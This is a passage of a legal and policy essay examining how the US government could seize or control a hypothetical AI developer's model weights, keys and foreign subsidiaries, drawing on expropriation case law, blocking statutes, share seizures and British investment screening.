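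Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 similarly lets a minister forbid compliance with a particular foreign measure. Ministers used it against the pipeline controls in 1982. The Act could matter to Tamarack because half of its key is in London.

All these statutes threaten the local company with penalties, so it has to choose which government to disobey. Its managers will probably consider where the group earns its money and where they themselves live. A statute can make them less willing to cooperate with the parent, but it cannot give the local company weights or keys it never had.

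### Could a developer leave?

A developer that expected such orders might try to move its head office abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the American executive branch could block the move and probably would.

To escape American control, a developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. Export controls cover the chips. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would need millions, so it could not move them in secret. The president could use IEEPA to block the payments and transfers needed to set up abroad. Banks and cloud companies would refuse to help because they also have to obey American law.

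Redwood Research argues that a developer would fall behind its competitors if it abandoned its American assets and started again elsewhere. Most of the large cloud companies' AI data centers are in the United States, and Washington can press foreign chipmakers, which depend on American equipment and software, to refuse the developer's new orders. Redwood also expects strong political support for blocking a departure, even to an allied country, because a developer that left would be very hard to bring back.

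The legal part of this argument is weaker than the practical part. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list, and IEEPA exempts informational materials. The Supreme Court also ruled against Trump's use of IEEPA for tariffs. Redwood Research replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas the act is meant for blocking transactions. In June, a single letter was enough to make Anthropic withdraw its best models, which supports Redwood's view that the government does not need an unassailable legal position. A company trying to move abroad would face the same threat of prosecution.

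Staff are a more serious difficulty. According to the essay, individuals could leave with their own money, but what they remember would probably not be enough to compete. Anthropic's history gives some reason to question this. Its founders left OpenAI, started the company in 2021, and built models that rivaled OpenAI's within a few years. But they did it in San Francisco, with American investors and computing power. A group that left for Paris or Abu Dhabi would need a government or a very rich backer to supply money and computing power, and chips would still be the hardest part to get.

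Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of where every developer's computing power is. Its argument fits the figures from Richardson and colleagues, which suggest that the American government could claim jurisdiction over about three quarters of the world's computing capacity. That share could fall as other countries build data centers run by their own operators, and China is developing its own chips.

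The essay therefore makes a good case that a whole company could not move and stay at the frontier, but that does not show that the home state controls what is already abroad. A host state that seizes a data center may want only to keep one existing model running on chips already in its territory, and for that it does not need the developer to stay competitive for years.

### Who would obey San Francisco

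Suppose the American government orders Tamarack to stop running its model everywhere. Engineers in San Francisco send the command, and the machines in Texas and Norway shut the model down within minutes. Norway might object and put an administrator in charge of the data center, as the French court did at Fruehauf. But the administrator would have neither half of the key, so the model would stay off until the Americans changed their minds or somebody supplied both halves.

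The Dublin subsidiary would stop selling access because it would no longer have any to sell. Its customers could sue it, as the geophone buyer did, and might win damages from any money in its Irish accounts.

The Emirati company is a supplier, not a subsidiary, so it owes Tamarack only what their contract requires. If it cut the site's outside connection before the command arrived, the model could run until the machines next restarted. The United States could threaten to withhold replacement chips, but that would take months to have much effect.

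An order to cooperate would be harder to carry out than an order to stop. If the American government wanted Tamarack to load the model on new machines for the army, the parent would need the half of the key held in London. Employees there would probably do what head office asked at first, because they do so every day, and might continue until a director resigned, a court intervened or a minister forbade it. A British minister who was ready could act within hours, while a private lawsuit might take weeks or longer. The Dutch court ruled against Sensor almost three months after Reagan extended the controls.

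A parent company that moved quickly could have London's half of the key copied to San Francisco during this delay. A British order the next morning could still stop the London staff from helping, but it could not take back the copy.

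## Seized property: what courts do with a foreign state's decree

Orders passed through a parent company work only as long as people abroad comply. If the company running the Norwegian data center refused to give up Tamarack's weights, the American government could ask a Norwegian court to rule that the government now owned them. Courts elsewhere have heard similar disputes over plywood, sugar, a dead king's savings and Cuban songs. English and American judges generally follow a territorial rule. They accept a foreign state's seizure of property that was in that state at the time, but refuse to give effect to its seizure of property in their own country.

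### Property in the seizing state

In June 1918, the Soviet government decreed that large sawmills and mechanized woodworking factories belonged to the Russian republic. The following January, officials took over a plywood factory and its stock at Staraja Russa, south of Petrograd. A Soviet trade delegate in London sold some of the plywood to the firm of James Sagor in August 1920. The factory's former owner, a Russian company called Luther, sued for the wood after it reached England.

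Luther won at first because Britain had not recognized the Soviet government. A few months later, Britain signed a trade agreement with the Soviets, and the Foreign Office confirmed that it now recognized them as the de facto government. The English Court of Appeal therefore ruled for Sagor in *Luther v Sagor* (1921). It treated recognition as retroactive, covering the 1918 decree and everything done under it.

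Luther had also argued that taking property without payment was too immoral for an English court to accept. Lord Justice Bankes replied that nobody was asking the court to enforce a Soviet law in England. The court only had to decide who owned goods in Russia when the Soviet state sold them, and Russian law settled that. Lord Justice Scrutton thought that calling a recognized government's laws immoral could provoke a war, so only ministers should do it, if anyone did. He added that British citizens, some of whom paid more than half their income in tax, could hardly condemn a state for preferring public ownership.

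American courts reach a similar result through the act of state doctrine, under which they decline to judge the validity of a foreign state's official acts within its own territory. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964). In July 1960, the United States cut its quota for Cuban sugar, and Cuba responded with a law allowing it to nationalize American-owned property. In August, Cuba seized the assets of a Cuban sugar company owned mainly by American shareholders. Workers were then loading some of the company's sugar onto a ship for a New York broker. The ship could not leave without the Cuban government's consent, so the broker signed a new contract to buy the same sugar from a Cuban state bank. After the ship sailed, the broker kept the money, about $175,000, and another Cuban state bank sued for it.

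The lower courts ruled against Cuba because the seizure was retaliatory, singled out Americans and did not provide adequate compensation. As compensation, Cuba had offered bonds lasting at least 30 years. It would pay interest only out of sugar sales to the United States above a certain price, and the average annual price had not reached that level in any of the previous ten years.

The Supreme Court reversed these rulings. It held that American courts would not examine a recognized government's taking of property within its own territory, even if the taking broke international law, unless a treaty or similar agreement settled the legal rules. The justices noted that states disagreed deeply about what they owed foreign owners. They also feared that a court's ruling could disrupt the American government's diplomacy, which could seek payment for all its citizens at once.

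Congress objected within months. The Michigan Law Review's *Sabbatino Doctrine Modified in Foreign Assistance Act of 1964* describes the provision it passed. American courts may no longer use the doctrine to avoid ruling on a property claim based on a confiscation after 1 January 1959 that broke international law, including its standards on compensation. The president can still ask a court to apply the doctrine in a particular case. When the sugar dispute went back to the lower courts, the Cuban bank lost under the new law. Judges have often confined the law to property that came to the United States after it was confiscated.

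English judges have their own exception for seizures that offend basic principles of justice. Mok (2005), in *Foreign Act of State and Public Policy Exceptions*, gives the example of the aircraft that Iraq took from Kuwait after invading the country. Iraq decreed that the aircraft belonged to it, but the House of Lords refused to accept the decree.

### Property in the court's own country

Revolutionaries killed King Faisal II of Iraq on 14 July 1958, and five days later the new republic confiscated all his dynasty's property. A bank in New York held $55,925 of the king's money and his 4,008 shares in a Canadian investment trust. Iraq claimed both and eventually sued the administrator of his estate. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled against Iraq in *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965).

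The judges held that American courts give effect to a foreign seizure of property in the United States only if it is consistent with American law and policy, and that confiscation by decree was not. Because Iraq could make rules for its own king's property abroad, American courts had to consider its decree, but they did not owe it the near-automatic respect they would have given it if the property had been in Baghdad.

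To decide where the bank balance was, the judges considered who could make the bank pay. As far as they knew, only an American court could. They left open whether the answer would change if the bank had an office in Iraq or was subject to Iraqi courts.

The territorial rule quite closely tracks whether the foreign government already controlled the property. Soviet officials had the plywood when they sold it. Cuba had kept the sugar from leaving by detaining the ship, which the Supreme Court treated as completing the seizure. Iraq, however, had never held the king's money and needed an American judge to obtain it. Accepting a completed seizure lets later buyers keep what they bought, but carrying out an incomplete one requires the court to take the property for the foreign government.

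### Allies in wartime

Two courts made exceptions during the Second World War. In May 1940, as German forces overran Norway, the Norwegian government decreed that it was taking over Norwegian ships outside the occupied area and their owners' claims against foreigners. It appointed an official, Øivind Lorentzen, to manage them. One of the claims was against Lydden, a London firm that had allegedly broken an agreement to charter a Norwegian ship to carry pulp to Scotland. Lydden argued that the claim was property in England, which a Norwegian decree could not transfer.

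The High Court ruled for Lorentzen in *Lorentzen v Lydden* (1942). Mr Justice Atkinson reasoned that the Norwegian decree was not confiscatory, that England and Norway were fighting together for their existence, and that public policy required the court to give effect to the decree.

The Dutch government, in exile in London, issued a similar decree covering Dutch residents' assets abroad. Tietz accused a Dutch company of taking securities and money worth about $48,000 from him, and his representative tried to claim the company's assets in New York. In *Anderson v. N.V. Transandine Handelmaatschappij* (1942), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that those assets now belonged to the Dutch state, so Tietz could not have them. The court described the state as, in effect, a trustee for its citizens. The state had promised to return the property three months after the emergency ended, and it was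 keeping the assets from an enemy that was by then also at war with the United States.

The State Department told the New York court that American policy was to give effect to the decree only against claims that arose in Dutch territory and benefited people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. It reserved its position on everyone else. The case is therefore little help to a foreign government whose decree would hurt American creditors.

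English judges later turned against the exception. In *Bank voor Handel en Scheepvaart N.V. v Administrator of Hungarian Property* (1951), usually called *Bank voor Handel v Slatford* and cited from the 1953 law reports, the British custodian of enemy property had taken and sold gold that a Dutch bank kept in London. The bank argued that the Dutch decree had already transferred the gold to the Dutch state. Mr Justice Devlin, in the Queen's Bench Division, refused to follow *Lorentzen* and held that an allied government's decree could not transfer property in England.

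The Court of Appeal rejected the exception more fully in 2003, in *Peer v Termidor*. Peer, a group of American-owned music publishers, had bought the rights to thousands of Cuban works before the revolution. Under a Cuban law of 1960, publishers lost their rights unless a Cuban institute approved their contracts. A Cuban publisher relied on this law to claim the British copyrights, arguing that the law freed musicians from unfair contracts, which English courts would also strike down.

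The judges ruled for Peer and disapproved of *Lorentzen*. According to Mok, they rejected a public policy exception because it would place English property law below a foreign state's law, require judges to assess the merits of foreign legislation, and leave owners uncertain, since public policy changes. In *Peer International Corporation and Others v Termidor Music Publishers* (2002), the trial judge had accepted that a national emergency might justify exceptions, but thought Parliament should make them.

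Briggs, an emeritus professor at Oxford, however, defends the wartime decision in *Lorentzen* in his paper *Learning the lesson of Lorentzen v Lydden*. He concedes that it is hard to justify under the usual rules on foreign law, but argues that these rules are only part of the common law and not always the most important part. The facts of 1941 give his view some force, since a strict ruling would have weakened a wartime ally's hold on shipping claims. But *Peer* is the later and higher authority, so a home state that relied on *Lorentzen* to plan a takeover would be taking a large risk in England.

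### Agreements between governments

The United States once agreed to give effect to a foreign state's seizure of property in New York. When President Roosevelt recognized the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviets transferred to the American government their claims to the American assets of nationalized Russian companies. Money from these claims was to help compensate Americans who had lost property in Russia.

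The American government then tried to collect. In *United States v Belmont* (1937), it sued the estate of a New York banker who had held a Russian company's deposit. The estate's *Respondents' Brief* relied on the territorial rule to argue that Soviet decrees had no effect on property in New York. In *United States v Pink* (1942), the government claimed what remained of a Russian insurer's New York branch, which foreign creditors also claimed. The government won both cases in the Supreme Court. New York's courts strongly opposed foreign confiscations, but the justices held that state policy had to give way to the president's agreement.

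In the Iraqi case, the Second Circuit explained that this did not overturn the territorial rule because the agreement had made the Soviet decrees consistent with American policy. Iraq had no such agreement, and the State Department had told the parties that it was leaving the question of King Faisal's property to the courts.

A state's seizure decree can take effect abroad if the government there supports it. The Soviet decrees of 1918 took effect in New York because the American government wanted them to and American citizens stood to gain.

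### Would a court accept a decree over weights?

Suppose the American government declares that it owns every copy of Tamarack's weights, wherever they are, but leaves the company itself with its shareholders. (Seizing the parent's shares would raise different issues.) It then asks a Norwegian court to order the release of the copy in Norway. None of the cases above would bind that court, but they suggest how the government might argue:

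1. The weights are property.
2. Their situs, or legal location, is the United States.
3. The decree is not penal, meaning that it does not punish anyone.
4. The United States pays compensation.
5. The Norwegian court should therefore accept the United States as the owner.

A court would probably find that the decree had taken property of some kind. Courts routinely decide who owns intangible property such as bank balances and copyrights, and the trial judge in *Peer* saw no reason to treat copyright differently because it is abstract. But Tamarack has several separate rights in its weights: its contract with the cloud company that stores the file, trade secret protection and perhaps copyright.

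These rights may each have a different situs, or legal location. If the court treats the weights as a file, they are on a disk in Norway. If it treats them as copyright, Mok explains that each copyright lies in the country whose law created it, so seizing the American one does not affect the Norwegian one. If it treats them as a contractual claim to the return of the file, it might consider who can make the cloud company comply, as the judges did with King Faisal's bank. Norwegian courts can compel the subsidiary that owns the machines, but American courts can compel its parent, which resembles the situation the judges in New York left open.

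Tamarack's weights would clearly be in the United States only if the court located them at their owner's home, as an English judge once did with bitcoin. A Norwegian court would have little reason to take that approach if it meant giving a foreign government something stored in Norway. The argument depends on the weights being in the United States, and that is its weakest premise. If they are in Norway, the American government needs an exception to the territorial rule, even if it has otherwise acted properly.

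Courts have long refused to enforce other countries' criminal penalties and taxes. Under this rule, the U.S. Supreme Court considers a law penal if it redresses a public wrong rather than a private one. In *Banco de Vizcaya v Don Alfonso* (1935), an English court refused to help enforce the Spanish republic's confiscation of its former king's property. A decree that took Tamarack's weights because its managers had been reckless might fail in the same way. A decree that described the takeover as a purchase for national defense would have a better chance of being enforced.

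Some courts go further and refuse to enforce foreign public law in general, meaning laws by which a state exercises its own governing powers. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this rule might be wider in Britain than in the United States, but it did not have to decide how far the rule went, because Cuba had completed its seizure on its own territory. The American government, by contrast, would be asking a Norwegian court to complete a seizure.

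A court can, however, respect a foreign prohibition without enforcing it. In *Regazzoni v. K. C. Sethia (1944) Ltd* (1956), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a contract between two traders who had planned to ship jute bags from India for resale in South Africa, a trade India had forbidden. A court might similarly refuse to help someone who had paid to have weights smuggled out of Texas. That would make smuggling less attractive, but it would not give the American government the copy in Norway.

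**Compensation.** The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so the owners would probably be paid eventually in a lawful takeover. The importance of payment depends on where the property was. For property inside the seizing state, *Luther* made payment irrelevant in England, while the 1964 statute can make it decisive in the United States. For property elsewhere, both wartime courts counted it in the decree's favor that the owners were not simply losing their assets. But the objections in *Peer* would apply equally if the foreign government had paid.

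The form of payment could also cause trouble. The United States has traditionally defended the standard that compensation must be prompt, adequate and effective. A government that took over a developer worth a trillion dollars might want to pay in long-term bonds, and foreign shareholders would compare these to the bonds Cuba offered for the property it seized.

So the American government could pay in full, avoid any hint of punishment, and still lose because the file was in Norway. It would have a better case if the Norwegian government supported the seizure.

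### Two identical copies

Only one party could have the plywood, but model weights can be copied. The American government could lawfully own the copy in Texas while Tamarack's shareholders, through the company, lawfully kept an identical copy in Norway, and either copy is enough to run the model.

If the property is the copy, there is no contradiction, because each file has one owner, just as two copies of a book can belong to different people. But owning a copy gives neither side the right to stop the other from using theirs. That right would have to come from trade secret law or copyright.

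The House of Lords decided a similar case in *Lecouturier v Rey* (1910), which the judges in *Luther* cited. France had dissolved the religious order that made the liqueur Chartreuse, and an official had taken over its distillery and French trademarks. The monks moved to Spain and kept making it from their secret recipe. The Lords ruled that the French seizure did not affect the English trademarks, so the monks could sell Chartreuse under that name in England and the new French owner could not. *Peer* allowed a similar division of rights in songs, with one owner holding the British rights and another potentially holding the Cuban rights.

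Such divisions can last because one owner can stop the other's bottles or records at the border. They would be harder to maintain for an AI model, because customers in many countries can use a copy in Norway over the internet. The American government could forbid Americans to use it, but would have to enforce the ban by blocking access or punishing users. It would also have no exclusive secret like the monks' recipe, which the French official did not get with the distillery. Anyone who holds the weights needs only the decryption key and the machines to run the model.

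Each side could also destroy much of the value of the other's copy. If Tamarack's shareholders published their copy, the American government would be left with a model that anyone could use. The shareholders would suffer the same loss if the government let its contractors work with its copy and one of them leaked it.

A court in a third country might have to decide who owns a copy of the weights and who owns the copyright. Suppose the American government copied the weights it took in Texas and sold the new copy to a British company. Under *Luther*, an English court would probably accept that the buyer owned its copy, because the government had taken the original in its own territory. But Tamarack might still hold any British copyright in the weights and could sue the buyer for infringement. In that case, the buyer would own the file but could not lawfully use it in Britain.

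### The copy in Norway

The American government might never need the Norwegian court, because the cloud company's subsidiary would probably obey its American parent if told to delete the copy or send it to Texas. A lawsuit is likely if Tamarack's shareholders hear of the order in time to ask a Norwegian judge to stop it.

The judge would then probably order everyone to leave the file where it was until the court decided who owned it. The order could matter more than the eventual ruling. The money from the Cuban sugar stayed with a receiver and then in escrow while the case went up to the Supreme Court, and Iraq's claim took more than seven years from the decree to the appeal court's judgment. Money keeps most of its value over such a delay, but an AI model may be obsolete within a year or two.

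If the case did reach judgment, a court that followed the territorial rule would rule against the United States. The American government's best reply would be that Norway itself asked foreign courts in 1940 to respect a decree over assets outside its territory, and an English judge agreed. The United States could say that it too was keeping something dangerous from a common enemy, and could strengthen the comparison by promising to return the weights after the emergency. The comparison would be much weaker in peacetime, or if the takeover was permanent. The Norwegian government could settle the matter more reliably by agreement with Washington, though it might need its parliament to pass a law.

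Losing in Norway would hurt the American government less than it first appears, because the file is encrypted and the government would hold the San Francisco half of the key, which it had seized on its own territory. Tamarack's shareholders would own a copy that they could not load again once the Norwegian machines restarted.

This protection depends entirely on the key. If an employee had kept a spare copy of the San Francisco half and the London staff supplied their half, the shareholders could run the model in Norway, using a file that still belonged to their company under the territorial rule.

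## Seized shares: controlling foreign subsidiaries through the parent

A Norwegian court would probably not recognize an American decree over the copy of Tamarack's weights in Norway. The American government could avoid needing the court's recognition by taking the shares in Tamarack's parent company instead. Tamarack would still own the weights, in Norway and everywhere else, and the government would own Tamarack through the parent.

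In the House of Lords' *Williams and Humbert Ltd v W. & H. Trade Marks (Jersey) Ltd* (1985), Lord Templeman used railways to explain the difference between seizing foreign property and seizing shares in the company that owns it. If Britain nationalized the lines from London to Newhaven and from Dieppe to Paris, it would get only the English line, under the territorial rule. But if an English company owned the French line and Britain took all the company's shares, the company would still own the line, so title to it in France would not change. France could still nationalize the line.

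The law usually treats shares as located where the company is registered. Under Delaware law, shares in Delaware companies are located in Delaware, wherever the shareholders live, so the United States could take a foreign investor's shares in Tamarack as well as an American's. The shares in the London subsidiary are located in England, but the American government would not need to seize them, because the parent already owns them.

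Taking the parent's shares also leaves Tamarack as the party to its existing contracts. But some contracts let the other party terminate if the company changes owners, so the government would want to check the agreements with the cloud companies first.

### From the parent's shares to the passwords

Owning the parent does not immediately give a government control of an office in another country. It has to go through six steps, and the attempt can fail at any of them:

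1. The government takes the parent's shares under a law that is valid at home. It may get too few votes if the law misses a special class of shares with extra voting rights.
2. It elects new directors of the parent, or the law appoints them. The old directors may challenge this in the home state's courts.
3. The new board casts the parent's votes in the subsidiary. A host court may refuse to accept that these directors represent the parent, or another shareholder may have a veto.
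4. Those votes replace the subsidiary's directors. In Britain, the statutory procedure for removing a director requires 28 days' notice, although the articles of a wholly owned subsidiary often give the parent a faster way.
5. The new directors file their names with the local companies register and ask the bank to take instructions from them. The registrar does not settle disputes about who the directors are, and a bank that hears of one may freeze the account.
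6. The staff let the new directors into the building and give them the passwords and keys. Whoever holds these may refuse, or may have left the country.

### Spain and the Rumasa group

The Mateos family owned Rumasa, the Spanish parent company of a large group. In June 1983, Spain passed a law that took all the shares in Rumasa and its Spanish subsidiaries. The stated reason was that the group's reckless speculation and borrowing threatened the economy, jobs and bank deposits. The former owners were to receive a fair price, which an expropriation jury in Madrid would set if the two sides could not agree.

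Rumasa still owned the shares in Williams & Humbert, an English subsidiary that sold Dry Sack sherry. Spain did not take those shares, but it now controlled Rumasa.

The group's new managers alleged that the family had moved the Dry Sack trademark to a Jersey company set up for the family's benefit, and that $46 million had been improperly diverted from one of the Spanish banks. Williams & Humbert sued in London to recover the trademark, while Rumasa and two of its banks sued over the money. The family denied wrongdoing and also wanted to argue that an English court should not help Spain enforce a confiscation.

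All five judges in the House of Lords rejected that defense. Lord Templeman pointed out that states everywhere acquire property compulsorily and that constitutions, including the American one, provide for it. Spain had already acquired the shares, so it had no Spanish law left to enforce in England. The English company was claiming its own property under English law, and it did not matter that the family would probably never have let it sue.

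The ruling strongly supports the share route, at least in England. It is weaker evidence about practical control, because Williams & Humbert was already following the new managers' instructions when it went to court.

### Russia and Yukos Finance

In 2006, a Moscow court declared Yukos Oil bankrupt and appointed a liquidator. Yukos Oil owned a Dutch company, Yukos Finance. The liquidator used Yukos Oil's vote to dismiss the Dutch company's directors, who challenged him in Amsterdam. In September 2007, after an auction in Moscow, he transferred the shares in Yukos Finance to a Russian company, Promneftstroy, for $307 million.

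The Amsterdam District Court ruled against the liquidator that October. It held that Russia had denied Yukos Oil a fair trial over the tax assessments that led to the bankruptcy, according to Ashfords' *Dutch Supreme Court confirms Yukos bankruptcy cannot be recognised in the Netherlands*. In 2010, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held the share transfer invalid for a different reason, the territorial limits of a foreign bankruptcy. The Dutch Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2013, so the courts had to return to whether the bankruptcy itself deserved recognition. The Supreme Court did not settle that question until January 2019, as Wessels and Kokorin note.

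The appeal judges had concluded in 2017 that the Russian authorities deliberately bankrupted Yukos Oil. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Russian court's declaration of Yukos Oil bankruptcy not recognised in the Netherlands* (2019), the judges found that Russia had imposed extremely high and illegitimate tax demands and given the company little time to pay and no proper chance to defend itself. They also found that the authorities had ignored its requests for a settlement and improperly auctioned its main production business.

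More than eleven years after the auction, the Supreme Court upheld the decision to refuse recognition on public policy grounds, though it acknowledged that this is an extreme measure. As a result, in the Netherlands the liquidator had never had authority to transfer the shares, and Promneftstroy had never owned them.

Rechtspraak's *Monetary claims against bankrupt Russian oil company Yukos* reports that the Amsterdam District Court also did not consider itself bound by Russian judgments on creditors' claims against Yukos Oil, partly because it was not certain that the Russian proceedings had been independent.

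### Why Spain won and Russia lost

Spain's parliament passed a public law that set out a procedure for valuing the shares, whereas Russia used tax and bankruptcy proceedings in which the company could not defend itself properly.

**Compensation.** Spain promised the former owners a fair price. Promneftstroy paid for the Yukos Finance shares, but the money went to the liquidator of a company that Russia had deliberately made insolvent.

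Spain gave a reason for the seizure that related to the group's own conduct, and the English judges did not investigate whether it was true. The Dutch judges examined the reasons for the Russian bankruptcy and found that the state had caused the debts it was claiming to collect.

Spain took the shares of Spanish companies and did not change who owned the English subsidiary's shares. The Russian liquidator, however, sold the shares of a Dutch company, so a Dutch court had to decide whether he had the power to sell them. Even if the Russian proceedings had been fair, he would have been asking more of the foreign court than Spain did.

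A Turkish case suggests that in England the form of a takeover can matter more than its motive. Hamdi Akin Ipek and his family controlled Koza Altin, a Turkish gold mining company with a subsidiary in London, Koza Ltd. In October 2015, a Turkish criminal judge appointed trustees to run Koza Altin over alleged links to terrorism. Ipek denied any crime and argued that the government was punishing him as a political opponent. An English judge later refused to extradite him because the prosecution was politically motivated.

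Ipek asked the English courts not to recognize the authority of Koza Altin's new directors, but the Court of Appeal ruled against him in *Koza Ltd & Anor. v Koza Altin Işletmeleri AS* (2022). The judges accepted that they could refuse to recognize directors appointed through a corrupt foreign judgment, even if the appointments were valid in Turkey. But a later decree had given control to a Turkish state fund, which had appointed the current directors. Their authority therefore came from legislation and an executive act, which English courts question only in extreme cases, such as the Nazi laws that stripped Jews of their citizenship. The court noted that it had earlier declined to extend this exception to expropriation without compensation, and that Turkey's Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights had already rejected Ipek's complaints.

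A home state that wanted control of an English subsidiary would therefore do better to take over the parent by statute than to manufacture a court case against it. Paying the owners would still be wise, since the group may have subsidiaries in countries whose courts give more weight to compensation.

### Owners who could not get in

In September 2015, shortly before the trustees arrived, Koza Ltd had also created two special "A" shares for Ipek and his brother. Only Ipek's remains. It cost £1 and carries almost no economic rights, but nobody, including Koza Altin's new directors, can appoint or remove a director of Koza Ltd without his written consent.

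Koza Altin owns all the ordinary shares in Koza Ltd and had put £60 million into the company. In *Koza Altin İşletmeleri AŞ v Koza Ltd & Anor* (2025), the High Court found that Ipek, the sole director, had excluded Koza Altin from the boardroom for nearly a decade. By then, the dispute had led to 17 hearings in the High Court, four in the Court of Appeal and one in the Supreme Court. Koza Ltd's cash reserves had fallen from about £67 million at the end of 2016 to just over £7 million in liquid funds in January 2025. Koza Altin disputes that the special share is valid, but nobody had brought that question to trial.

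Koza Altin asked the court to wind up Koza Ltd without a full trial. The judge would have found grounds to wind it up, but during the hearing Ipek promised to stop disputing the new directors' authority. The judge refused the request because Koza Altin could then try instructing Ipek by shareholder resolution. Winding up would be a poor remedy for a government that needed the subsidiary's staff and systems intact.

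The dispute over Arm China shows that an owner can fail even at the last step. Arm, a British chip designer, ran its Chinese business through a joint venture in which it held slightly less than half the shares and Chinese investors held the rest. In June 2020, the joint venture's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest, but he refused to leave.

Wu was the company's registered legal representative, the person authorized to act for it under Chinese law, and he kept its seal. A Chinese company's seal works much like an authorized signature elsewhere, so Wu could keep issuing documents in the company's name and obstruct the filings needed to replace him. He stayed in charge for almost two years, until the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative in April 2022 and the board regained control.

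Nobody had expropriated Arm China, and its main shareholders agreed that Wu should leave. A foreign government that had just seized the parent could expect less help from the local registry.

### Whose company is it?

The share route works in law because a subsidiary keeps its own nationality when its parent changes hands. But *Corporate National Identity* (Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak, 2026) explains that states decide a company's nationality in several ways. The traditional tests are based on where the company is registered, where it is managed, or who controls its shares. A state may use one test for company law and another for national security.

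In 1916, the House of Lords had to decide whether a company registered in England could be an enemy when its directors and nearly all its shareholders were German. The judges looked at who controlled the company. In the *Barcelona Traction* case in 1970, the International Court of Justice looked instead at where the company was registered, and did not let Belgium bring a claim on behalf of a company with Belgian owners because it was registered in Canada.

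Milhaupt and colleagues see two newer tests emerging. One is based on where a company's data is and who can reach it, and the other on how much influence a government has over the company, whether or not it owns shares. In 2024, the United States passed a law treating the video app TikTok as controlled by a foreign adversary, although TikTok's parent was registered in the Cayman Islands and global institutional investors owned 60 percent of it. The US Supreme Court upheld the law mainly because the Chinese authorities might get access to TikTok's data or manipulate what users saw.

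These tests could produce different results for Tamarack's London subsidiary, which is English by registration and American by control. After a nationalization, its registration would not change, but a foreign government would control it, and the British government could treat it as a security risk. If the British government looked at access to the model, it would also see that the London staff hold half of the key. A host state can act on such concerns without taking any shares. Italy used its investment screening powers to strip Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned company, of its governance rights in the tire maker Pirelli, although Sinochem remained the largest shareholder.

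### Tamarack's London and Dublin companies

Suppose Congress passes a law that takes all the shares in Tamarack's parent and pays the owners a fair price. This closely resembles what Spain did, so an English court would very probably accept the new board in San Francisco. If the London company's articles allow it, the board could replace the London directors the same day. Otherwise, it could usually appoint enough extra directors to outvote them while the notice period ran.

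The London directors, old or new, owe their duties to the London company. They must exercise independent judgment and try to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders. Since Tamarack is the only shareholder, this usually means doing what Tamarack wants. Under the standard English articles, shareholders can also direct the board by special resolution, which needs 75 percent of the votes.

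Lawyers disagree about when a director may refuse such an instruction. Koza Altin had passed a resolution requiring Koza Ltd to sell its main mining project, with some of the payments going directly to Koza Altin. The High Court judge could see why Ipek objected, since Koza Ltd would lose its largest asset without receiving the full price. He found it much harder to see how a director could resist a sale to an independent buyer at a commercial price if the shareholder thought the sale was in the company's interests. He did not have to decide either point.

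The same distinction would matter for London's half of the key. If the London company holds it for the parent, the directors have little reason to withhold it. If the key protects research that the London company owns, giving it away could amount to an unlawful payment to the shareholder. The American government could resolve this objection by having the parent pay a fair price, but it could not overcome a British law or order forbidding the handover, because directors have to obey the law of the country they work in.

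In Dublin, money would be a bigger difficulty than access. Irish directors must act in good faith in the interests of their company, though they may take account of the interests of the shareholder who appointed them. At least one director generally has to live in the European Economic Area unless the company posts a bond, so the American government could not simply fill the board with officials from Washington. If the government reserved the model for the army, the Dublin company might keep taking customers' money for a service it could no longer provide. Directors who knowingly allowed this could become personally liable for the company's debts, so even loyal ones might stop sales.

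Controlling both boards still would not give the American government the half of the key held in London. The new directors could order the employees to supply it, dismiss those who refused, and ask an English judge to order them to hand it over. The judge could jail anyone who disobeyed. That threat might work on an engineer who had it in a safe, but it would be useless if the engineer had already destroyed the only copy. The American government would then own Tamarack and all its encrypted files, but it could not decrypt them.

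## Host states that block a takeover or take control themselves

One engineer's refusal or a British minister's order could leave the American government owning Tamarack without London's half of the key. Under the Key Attributes, a host state may act alone against a foreign bank's branch, but it should first consult the home state. No such arrangement exists for AI developers, so a host state can use any power its own law gives it. It can refuse to recognize the change of ownership, restrict the model, or take control of whatever the developer has on its territory.

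### Investment screening

Many states review foreign purchases of companies that matter for national security. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer needs a minister's approval to acquire more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company that does certain kinds of work in Britain in any of 17 sectors. AI is one of these sectors, but the original regulations covered only AI used for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Those regulations would probably cover a general-purpose model that can find software flaws.

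The Act would probably cover a nationalization, although Parliament had ordinary purchases in mind. A person gains control of a company by acquiring a right or interest in it. The Act does not require the previous owner to agree, and it does not exempt foreign governments. Parliament exempted some involuntary changes, such as the rights that an administrator exercises over an insolvent company, and would hardly have needed to do so if the Act covered only voluntary purchases. The Act counts interests held through a chain of majority stakes, so a government that took Tamarack's Delaware parent would also acquire the London subsidiary. The English courts do not seem to have considered whether the Act covers nationalizations.

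If the American government took the shares without British approval, the acquisition would be void under British law. The former owners would not get their shares back, because a Delaware court would apply American law, but in London the new board could lose its authority over the subsidiary. The House of Lords accepted Spain's takeover of Rumasa, but no British statute made that change of ownership void. Taking the shares, which otherwise works well in England, may therefore depend on a minister's consent. The minister can also approve an acquisition afterwards, which would give Britain something to bargain with.

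A review can take 30 working days, and a full assessment at least another 30, but the minister can issue an interim order as soon as they have called in a takeover for review. The order can, for example, forbid the London staff to send their half of the key abroad. It can also appoint someone to supervise or run the company's activities. The Act also covers assets, including valuable information such as source code and algorithms, so a minister could probably use it against the transfer of a key or a copy of the weights.

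Britain has used the Act to undo a completed purchase. In November 2022, a minister ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 percent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, that it had bought the year before. Nexperia sold the factory to an American company.

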